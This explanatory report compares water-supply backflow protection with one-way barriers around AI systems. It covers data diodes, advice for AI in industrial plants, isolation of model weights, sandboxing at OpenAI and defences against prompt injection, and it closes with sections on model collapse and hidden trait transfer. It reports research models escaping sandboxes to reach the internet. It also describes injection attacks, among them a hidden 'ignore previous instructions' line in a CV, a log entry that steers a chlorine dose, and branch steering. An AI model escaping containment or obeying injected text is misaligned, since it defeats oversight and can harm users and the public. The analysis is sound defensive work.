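A data diode does not inspect what passes in the permitted direction. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh say theirs passes on everything from the sending side without interpreting it. A diode that carries email into a secret network will also carry malicious attachments, although they can't send secrets back through it. The lack of inspection matters most when the permitted direction leads toward the equipment or data that needs protection.

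A diode also controls traffic only on its own link. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that the two networks have no other connection, except perhaps more diodes of the same kind pointing the same way. Water utilities apply the same rule to a customer's service lines. A second route can easily arise. Story and den Besten, for example, automated their experiments by joining the two computers on their test bench with an ordinary two-way network cable alongside the diode. This was harmless in a laboratory, but if an engineer at a power station forgot to remove such a cable, the diode would give no protection.

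Data can also escape by physical routes that nobody intended as connections. The Fort Fox design uses optical fibre partly to limit electromagnetic coupling, and its security target requires a power supply that nobody can interfere with from the receiving network. The site must also meet the stricter of the two networks' requirements for physical protection. *Grokya* (Farinha, 2015), a thesis about a small home server for private data, adds electromagnetic and thermal isolation to a design that already has a data diode.

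These routes mainly threaten secrecy, because a leak does its damage as soon as an outsider picks it up. A stray signal can harm the trusted side's integrity only if something on that side receives it and acts on it. These routes are therefore a smaller risk for a pumping station that sends its sensor logs to an AI system than for an intelligence agency.

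## Where are one-way barriers already used around AI systems?

Cybersecurity agencies recommend one-way data transfers for industrial plants that use AI, and OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. Few of these arrangements are as strict as a data diode.

Hardware, software or policy can make a barrier one-way. A hardware barrier, such as a data diode, has no return path for data. A software barrier, such as a firewall, has a return path but blocks it. Under a policy barrier, people could send data back, but a rule forbids it. Policy is the weakest of the three because one employee can break the barrier by plugging in the wrong memory stick.

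### Industrial plants

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate led the work. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. The advice uses the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into layers. The table applies the model to a water treatment plant.

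| Level | Example in the plant | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensors, pumps, valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | The controller that sets the chlorine dose | Small models that detect anomalies or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens for the filters | Models that warn operators of early equipment faults |
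| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Models that predict when equipment needs maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, billing, email | Language models and AI agents, possibly working on exported data |

Levels 0 to 3 run the plant, so they are the trusted side. A language model that analyses the readings would typically sit at level 4 or 5. CISA encourages operators to push data out to such a system, without giving it persistent access into the OT network:

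sensor → controller → historian → staging server → AI system

Anyone who took over an AI system with persistent access would have a constant route to the pumps. If the plant pushes data out instead, it opens each connection itself. For data that continues to business networks, CISA recommends "one-way transfer patterns and audited staging buffers". A staging buffer is a holding area between two networks, and auditing it creates a record of what passed through. CISA does not specify whether hardware or software should make the transfer one-way, and all of the advice is voluntary.

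Another of CISA's examples is a maintenance system with read-only access to the plant's data. This is less safe if the system fetches the data itself, because its requests have to travel into the plant and only software stops it from sending anything other than read requests.

### Why a push is still two-way

Suppose the historian sends its readings to an AI server every ten seconds over an ordinary TCP connection. Besides TCP acknowledgments, the server normally returns a short response confirming that it received everything. The plant's firewall lets the response in because the historian opened the connection.

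If each response is 200 bytes long, the amount of data entering the plant is:

8,640 responses a day × 200 bytes ≈ 1.7 megabytes a day

Whether those bytes can do harm depends on how the historian's software handles them. If it checks only for a confirmation, a response containing a wrong chlorine setting has no effect. But the software might have a flaw that lets a malformed response run as a program, or an engineer might later add a feature that reads new settings from the response. The AI side could then affect the plant without opening a connection, as in backsiphonage.

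A staging server reduces this risk because the historian receives replies only from a machine that the plant controls, and an intruder on the AI side would have to take over that machine first. The server is a little like the open tank below a water air gap, except that a two-way pipe still connects the tank to the main. A diode between the historian and the staging server would block the server's replies entirely, but the plant would then need stand-in programs on both sides of it.

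Sensor logs suit a diode well because a lost reading seldom matters when another follows ten seconds later. In the Fort Fox diode's industrial use, an AI system could replace the people watching from outside. But CISA's worked example of an AI purchase involves a fictional generator, so it doesn't show how many plants have put a diode in front of an AI system.

### What a push leaves unprotected

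Pushing data outward does not protect its confidentiality. CISA warns that pressure and flow readings can reveal what an organisation is doing, and that a model trained on them may retain traces of them for longer than the plant would have kept the readings. It therefore prefers plants to send only the features or summaries the AI system needs. The outgoing data can also interfere with the plant's own network traffic. In the generator example, data collection must not push network use above 80 percent of capacity.

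AI that is already on the trusted side leaves a bigger gap in the barrier. Manufacturers increasingly build AI into industrial equipment, and some of their devices need an internet connection to work. A chlorine controller that contacts its manufacturer's cloud service has its own connection out of the plant, like a factory's second service line with no backflow preventer. CISA advises operators to ask for a list of the software in each product, find out whether the product can run without a continuous connection, and keep the ability to turn off its AI features. These measures are protection by policy because they rely on contracts and the manufacturer's honesty.

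The plant also has to do something with the AI system's advice. If the system recommends a lower chlorine dose, somebody must carry the recommendation back:

AI system → engineer → plant's usual approval process → controller

CISA advises limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

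Operators should also decide in advance how poorly an AI system can perform before the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. That fallback works only if staff can still run the plant without AI, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode their skills. CISA suggests training staff to check the system's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. In a water plant, an operator could test a sample by hand before accepting an AI output that indicates too much chlorine.

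### A draft standard for AI developers

AI developers face the opposite problem from a plant operator, because their most valuable asset is the AI system itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes strict isolation for the most capable models. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft sets requirements for future facilities and does not describe an existing one. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

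Thiergart and colleagues mainly aim to stop the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because whoever has them can run a copy of the model. The attacker they have in mind is a state with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft also covers sabotage and mentions models that might try to copy themselves out. They leave measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, to later versions, but they argue that defences against states already overlap substantially with defences against such systems.

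The design has an outer network, which may cover several sites but has no connection to any external network. Inside it are smaller networks called Weight Enclaves, where the weights are. Data and code move inward in stages:

outside data → staging area → screening → outer network

tested and signed code → Weight Enclave

Software screens all incoming data for content that could corrupt a model or make it misbehave. Flagged data stays in quarantine, and people review all of it or a sample. This inward barrier is a filter, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their draft builds on a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalogue lists hardware that enforces one-way flow as one possible method, but the draft's own additions on information flow call for staging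 and screening instead.

Traffic out of a Weight Enclave passes through a link with a physical limit on its speed. The limit works because the weights are far larger than anything else that needs to leave. The draft leaves the exact speed open, but the principle is easy to calculate for a model of one terabyte:

time to copy = size of model ÷ speed of link

| Speed of link | Time to copy the model | Time to send a 500-byte command |
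|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4 millionths of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 4 thousandths of a second |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 0.4 seconds |

Compressing the weights would shorten a theft, but at the two lower speeds it would still take long enough for somebody to notice. The same limit is useless against contamination because a harmful command is tiny, just as a pipe too narrow to drain a reservoir could still carry 2.5 gallons of weedkiller into a water main.

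To save capacity on the link, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or sending out only a plan for an experiment that weaker models would then carry out. All three protect the weights. But a sabotaged plan would fit through the link as easily as a good one, and a weaker model might carry it out. The draft does require such experiments to run in confined machines with limited privileges, outside the Weight Enclaves.

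When a transfer is too large for the link, people carry the data on encrypted storage devices. The hardware limit doesn't cover these transfers, so they rely on policy instead, and the draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. The draft acknowledges that this arrangement could make it impractical to train a model across distant sites.

Where a link runs between two sites, the draft requires the developer to install at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that one company's mistake does not disable both. The backflow trade takes less care to prevent this kind of common-cause failure, since the check valves in a double check assembly normally come from the same factory.

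### OpenAI's research environments

Developers can also isolate a model to protect everyone else from it, which is closer to what a water utility does. In 2017, before today's models existed, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy published guidelines for building sandboxes, isolated computing environments in which researchers could study AI systems safely. OpenAI has since had to rely on sandboxes for very capable models, and the sandboxes have not always contained them.

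After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. According to OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company then paused some training for two weeks, strengthened its sandboxes and added controls to separate risky work from the internet and from its other internal networks. It designed the controls so that breaking into one part would not be enough to get out, much as a double check assembly has a second valve to stop backflow if the first fails.

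The next failure came within weeks, when OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the July incident had proved insufficient. In August OpenAI was still moving many workloads to the new controls, so the failure may reflect an unfinished change more than a weak design. In either case, planning several layers of controls did not guarantee that they would work.

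OpenAI published its current rules on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. Any research model that gets online triggers an automatic pause and an alert to the company's security team. OpenAI did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to breach.

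These rules block live traffic in both directions, so they resemble a closed valve more than a check valve. They apply only to the research stage. Once a model has passed further tests, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, and OpenAI then relies on the model's behaviour and monitoring. On the day OpenAI published the rules, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments.

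### The 35-second halt

When a barrier fails, OpenAI needs to stop the model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If the system goes down, output stops too. A water air gap has the same advantage, because a breakdown interrupts the supply without letting water flow backward. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room could halt harmless research.

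The 35 seconds begin with the decision, so the total delay depends mostly on how long it takes to reach one. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system bringing up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. At those speeds, a halt could come an hour after the first sign of trouble:

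30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 60 minutes 35 seconds

The automatic pause should remove most of that delay when a model reaches the internet. A one-megabit-per-second link can still carry 4.4 megabytes in 35 seconds, so the pause limits the damage from a leak but can't prevent one.

An alarm also has to lead to action. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus vite*, reports that OpenAI changed its procedures partly because an alert failed to produce the expected stop. Discharge from a relief valve is likewise useless as a warning if nobody acts on it. Monitoring also requires more computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that it added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

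### What enforces each barrier

Arrangements that look similar on a network diagram can depend on quite different things.

| Arrangement | Permitted flow | Enforced by | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant pushes readings over an ordinary connection | Out of the plant, with replies coming in | Software | A flaw in the program that reads the replies |
| Plant pushes readings through a diode | Out of the plant only | Hardware | A second cable |
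| Engineer approves AI advice | Into the plant after review | Policy | Approval without a real check |
| SL5 outer network (draft) | Screened data in, no external network link | Hardware for the missing link, software and people for the screening | A new cable, or harmful data that passes the screening |
| SL5 Weight Enclave (draft) | Both ways, with limited speed outward | Hardware for the speed, software for the content | Anything harmful and small |
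| OpenAI's research environments | No live internet traffic either way | Mainly software, as OpenAI describes them | A flaw in the isolation |

The strictest arrangements for AI developers are still proposals, while those that OpenAI describes using depend mainly on software. One reason is that AI research needs data to move in both directions. A treatment plant can send its readings out through a diode and lose little, because they are useful even if nothing comes back. A research laboratory must put code and data into its isolated environment and get results out, so a single diode that prevented leaks would also stop the research.

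## What if the AI system has to send something back?

An AI system behind a strict one-way barrier can watch a treatment plant but can't help run it. It may predict that a pump will fail next week, but the prediction can't go back through the data diode to the plant's maintenance schedule. Most uses of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, need a return path because the agent has to change something, for example by booking a repair, paying an invoice or adjusting a setting.

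### Treatment instead of a valve

California allows utilities to turn treated sewage into drinking water and put it straight into the public supply. A backflow preventer is no use here, because the flow toward the main is intentional. The utility has to clean the water on the way and keep checking that the treatment works.

EPA's *Summary of California’s Water Reuse Guideline or Regulation for Direct Potable Water* explains how the state decided on the amount of treatment. It assumed the worst sewage it could expect, with a billion norovirus gene copies per litre, and aimed for less than one infection per 10,000 people a year. For viruses, that takes a 16-log reduction. Each log cuts the number to a tenth:

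10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁻⁷ gene copies per litre

That is one copy in ten million litres. The state then added 4 logs in case a treatment process fails, for a total of 20. No single process may count for more than 6, so three could reach at most 18. The rules require at least four, including a membrane, a chemical treatment and ultraviolet light. A tear in the membrane is unlikely to dim the lamps too, so this mix guards against common-cause failure better than two identical check valves do.

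Instruments monitor every process continuously. If they can't show that a process is working, the utility must count it as removing nothing. If the counted total for virus removal drops below 16 logs, the control system must automatically stop delivering the water.

A return path from an AI system could use the same combination of different kinds of checks, constant monitoring and automatic shut-off. The log-reduction arithmetic is harder to apply, because an attacker, unlike a virus, can reword a message until it passes. A filter that catches 99 percent of harmful messages achieves a 2-log reduction, but if each new wording had an independent 1 percent chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

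### Ways to narrow a return path

An operator who can't close the return path can still restrict what fits through it.

| Method | What it keeps out | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the result and types it in | Malicious code, hidden text, large files | Bad advice, typing errors |
| A fixed menu of permitted values | Commands, free text and anything else not on the menu | The wrong choice from the menu |
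| Limits that separate equipment enforces | Values outside the limits, even if an attacker controls the AI side | A harmful value within the limits |
| Staged transfer with inspection | Whatever the inspection recognises as harmful | Harmful content that looks normal |

Having a person retype the AI system's output works a little like a water air gap, since no file or connection crosses the barrier. But the person has to read the output carefully. Suppose the system proposes a setting every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and one proposal in 1,000 is harmful. The operator would see a harmful one about every ten days, and by then might be approving proposals out of habit. A persuasive explanation from the system could make this worse. Retyping therefore suits rare decisions, such as whether to replace a pump, better than frequent ones.

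Each choice from a menu of nine values carries about 3.2 bits of information (log₂ 9), so a system making 96 choices a day would need about 13 days to spell out a 500-byte (4,000-bit) command. The command would do nothing unless a program in the plant collected the choices and ran them as code.

Limits work only if the AI side can't change them, for example by editing the file that contains the maximum. Where AI updates a plant's control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person steps in.

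With staged transfer, the plant must carry out exactly what the inspector approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a way to ensure this for office agents. Suppose an agent asks to email an invoice to a manager. Software outside the agent's control checks the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, and ties its approval to that exact request. A separate program, the only one that can send email, then compares the request with the approval. If the agent has changed the recipient after approval, the program does not send the email. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every permitted request is what the user wanted.

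### An AI system that proposes a chlorine dose

Small rural treatment plants typically disinfect with chlorine alone. The US National Science Foundation article *Inexpensive monitoring process powered by machine learning could aid in water treatment* explains that operators try to leave enough free chlorine in the water after the rest has reacted with contaminants. They often have to estimate the dose. Machine learning can help with this, and Sato, Belo and colleagues (2025) present one such model in *Hybrid machine learning model for disinfectant dosing in small-scale water treatment*.

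Suppose a plant lets an AI system propose the dose within fixed bounds. The plant's readings go out through a data diode, and only a whole number from 0 to 8 can come back, over a separate one-way link:

plant readings → data diode → AI system → number from 0 to 8 → dose controller

The controller reads 0 as 1 milligram of chlorine per litre (mg/L) and adds 0.25 for each step, up to 3 mg/L. It ignores any other message. These bounds are illustrative, not legal limits.

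In simplified form, the chlorine that remains in the water is:

free chlorine = dose − demand

The demand is the amount that reacts with whatever is in the water. If it varies from 0.5 to 2.5 mg/L over the year and the plant wants 0.5 mg/L left over, the right dose varies from 1 to 3 mg/L, so the bounds can't be any tighter than that.

| Demand | Right dose | Free chlorine at the lowest permitted dose | Free chlorine at the highest permitted dose |
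|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg/L | 1 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L | 2.5 mg/L |
| 1.5 mg/L | 2 mg/L | None | 1.5 mg/L |
| 2.5 mg/L | 3 mg/L | None | 0.5 mg/L |

An attacker with complete control of the AI side could not order a dose of 50 mg/L or load a program into the controller. But bounds that are wide enough for the whole year also allow some doses that are wrong on a particular day. On a day with high demand, the attacker could send a 0, and the water would leave the plant with no free chlorine.

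A separate chlorine sensor downstream could catch this. If free chlorine fell below, say, 0.2 mg/L, the controller would override the AI system with a preset dose. But if the water takes 30 minutes to reach the sensor and the plant treats 1,000 litres a minute, 30,000 litres will have received too little chlorine before the controller responds. A sensor that reads too high would defeat this limit, and if the AI system uses the same sensor, one fault would give both it and the controller false readings.

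The plant could also limit how fast the dose can change. If the dose can move only one step every 15 minutes, going from 3 mg/L to 1 takes two hours, which gives operators time to notice. But the same rule delays a correct increase when a storm muddies the river and the demand jumps. The plant also needs a rule for when no proposals arrive, because if the controller keeps the last dose, that dose may be wrong by evening.

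### How text can carry an attack

An attacker may not need to break into the AI side. In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions contained in text that it was only supposed to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of software that uses a language model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview.

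The model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text containing both the recruiter's instructions and the CV, and nothing inside it reliably separates the two. David C thinks developers may never fully solve this problem, and recommends using ordinary software to restrict what a model can do once somebody has fooled it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper in which 11 researchers similarly propose designs that deliberately stop agents from doing arbitrary tasks, much as a fixed menu does.

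The chlorine plant could suffer the same kind of attack. Its outgoing data might include the maintenance log, and a contractor could write in the log that the demand meter is faulty and the dose should be as low as possible:

log entry → data diode → AI system → 0 → lowest dose

The diode passes the entry because it passes everything sent in the permitted direction. The controller accepts the 0 because it is one of the permitted values, so every barrier has worked as designed. The equivalent in a water system is pollution that enters at the river intake and reaches customers in the normal direction of flow.

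California tackles part of this problem at the source by requiring sewage works that supply water for reuse to have a programme to control what industry discharges into the sewers. The chlorine plant could likewise send only meter readings and leave out the log, but the AI system would then not receive genuine reports of faulty meters.

David C also passes on the rule that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is close to Biba's low-water mark policy for programs that read lower-quality data. Under this rule, an AI system that had read the contractor's entry could not propose a dose unless the contractor was allowed to set one.

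### Labelling data by trust

Information-flow control for agents is a more precise version of this idea. Software labels each piece of data by its source and gives the same label to anything derived from it. Before the agent takes a consequential action, the software checks the labels and blocks the action if it depends on untrusted data.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system, FIDES, at Microsoft. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. An ordinary agent reads the emails itself, so a malicious line in one of them could change what it does next. In FIDES, the model that plans the work sees only a placeholder for the untrusted text. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the emails and writes the summary:

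emails → placeholder → second model → summary, also behind a placeholder → colleague

An attacker could still make the summary blank, but could not add a step to the plan.

Some plans depend on what the text contains, as when a user wants a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. For these, the second model can return a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, and the planning model is allowed to see that answer. Costa and colleagues think a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, though it can still be wrong. They did not include this feature in their main tests.

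CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, writes the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. One model sees only the request and turns it into a short program:

get last email → second model finds Bob's address → send reminder to that address

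The second model can't add steps, but a malicious email could make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL also records that the address came from an email, so a policy can allow reminders to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other. Users have to write and maintain these policies. Willison also worries that people who are constantly asked for approval will start saying yes to everything.

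### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, with attacks hidden in the data. The CaMeL figures below come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which reran the banking tasks. The FIDES percentages are averages weighted by the number of tasks in each area.

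| Test | Comparison | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, all areas | Ordinary agent → FIDES with policy checks | 82% → 52% | 152 → 0 |
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | Policy checks off → on | 67% → 38% | 1 of 240 → 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | Policy checks off → on | 71% → 38% | 4 of 382 → 0 of 357 |
| SecureClaw, all areas | Ordinary agent → SecureClaw | 70% → 61% | 198 of 629 → 4 of 629 |

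The tests used different models and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the systems. FIDES can complete some tasks that policy checks would otherwise block, since an ordinary agent with the same kind of checks completed only 41 percent of them. But its perfect security score depends on Costa and colleagues labeling every data field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, and a real operator would not have that list. They also left out a few attacks that they thought the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful.

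CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks even without policy checks. Garby and colleagues count 97 of the 144 pairings of banking task and attack as needing a step that the agent's plan would never contain.

Some of the work is lost because the models have limited skill at planning around data they can't see. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policy checks on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This part of the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

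The rest of the loss is by design. Seven of the 16 banking tasks require the agent to decide what to do from the data it finds, and many tell it to read a file and follow the instructions there. After the agent has read the file, FIDES blocks the payment.

### Attacks that get past the labels

Labels protect only what the software tracks, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a customer's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret if it changes. If it doesn't change, it keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues responded by building a small programming language, with computer-checked proofs that its labels hold. *CaMeLoT* (2026) also verifies the plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies only when the agent calls a tool.

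Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a malicious instruction. The first agent fetched the data, and the second pasted a summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

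The remedy was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent. With the separate channels, none of 4,745 attacks succeeded. On AssetOpsBench, the change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points.

A plan with many alternatives gives an attacker more options to exploit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo, because the planning model has to prepare for whatever might appear. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the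 attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried cross-checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but attacks got past both defences.

Even without attacks, their system kept at most 57 percent of leading models' performance. A later system, in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), completed 36 of 86 matched tasks, while Foerster and colleagues' version completed 22. In the chlorine plant, branch steering would be possible if the plan said to use the lowest dose whenever the log lists a faulty meter. The contractor's entry would then trigger a step that the plan already allowed.

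Garby and colleagues ran 1,296 attacks against an agent written in their own programming language, and two succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent can complete this task only by explicitly marking the untrusted file as trusted. Without that step, it can pay neither the attacker nor the real bill. The labels show that the payment details came from a file, but not whether the bill is genuine. The contractor's log entry has the same problem, since the meter may really be faulty and someone has to inspect it to find out.

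## Can a one-way rule keep AI output out of trusted data?

Data can also be the trusted side. A utility's archive of chlorine readings or a library of scientific papers may need protection from AI output as much as a pump does, and so may the text that developers use to train new models. A simple rule would let AI systems read such data but never write to it, which is Biba's integrity rule with the AI system at a low level:

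archive → AI system → separate file for AI output

Suppose a chlorine sensor fails for an hour and an AI system estimates the missing readings. Under the rule, the estimates go into the separate file and the gap stays in the archive, so an engineer can still see years later what the sensor did and did not record.

A one-way rule also keeps out a lot of AI output that is correct and useful. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm AI output does to a collection, and on whether anyone could find and remove the harmful part.

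### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality in AI models trained on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) divides it into two stages. Early on, models lose rare content. Later, their output has little in common with the original data and often varies much less.

Rare content disappears first because of sampling. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is:

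0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A model trained only on those documents would know nothing about the disease, and neither would its successors.

To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation, and they repeated the process. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. The models got only slightly worse when a random 10 percent of the original text was kept in each generation, but the comparison is not exact because those models were also trained for twice as long.

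Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained successive small language models on children's stories. Errors increased when they replaced the previous data with each model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the existing data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but doesn't show that humans need to have written it.

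They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. Let e be the squared error that one round of training adds. If new data replace the old, every generation adds another e. If data accumulate, generation i trains on i equal batches, of which only one is new. The noise in that batch has a weight of 1/i, so it adds only e/i² to the squared error:

replacing, after n generations: e + e + e + … = n × e

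accumulating: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65e

Accumulation did not preserve everything. In a test with image models, the generated faces kept their main features but lost details such as glasses.

Later work mostly supports the milder view. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers deleting all their earlier data, though they take the loss of rare content seriously. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text were 5 to 10 times faster to reach the same accuracy in predicting text as models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on AI-written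 textbooks did worse than models trained on web text. The study covers only one generation of models, so it can't show what happens after several.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes further, with models trained entirely on AI-generated text. In multiple-choice tests, they came within 4.7 percentage points of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained on far more text. But the generated text was based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles, so the method still needs a reliable source to start from.

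Theoretical results are less reassuring than the experiments. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving as its training data grow, even if as little as 0.1 percent of the data is AI-generated. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions. The experiments suggest that developers can use AI text without collapse if they also keep the original documents. A read-only archive would preserve the knowledge of which documents those are.

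### Traits hidden in the data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to that trait. This kind of contamination, called subliminal learning, is harder to see.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the teacher's base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They never gave the student the instruction. They also fine-tuned a control student on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.

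In one test with a Qwen model, the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, and the student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But results varied widely. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect.

Skills can pass this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then fine-tuned a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent.

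The effect is much weaker when the two models have different origins. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between OLMo and Qwen models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some, mostly in very small models. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97 percent of students named the teacher's animal more readily than any control did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19 percent of students did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

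The training method also affects whether a trait passes from teacher to student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the transfer to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reject that explanation. In their test with a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on chose cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully retrained student. But full retraining also passed on the trait when they used far more data, so it only makes the transfer harder.

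Inspecting the data may not reveal the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a trait-carrying teacher's numbers from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Testing the student can also miss the trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it received the same opening instruction as in training, but in 13 percent when it received none. The rate before training was 9 percent.

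A filter can reject only what people know how to measure, and the water-quality sensors that Schneider and colleagues tried on backflow had a similar limit. Detection is improving, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a hidden trait from changes in the student model's weights, but only after the student has learned the trait.

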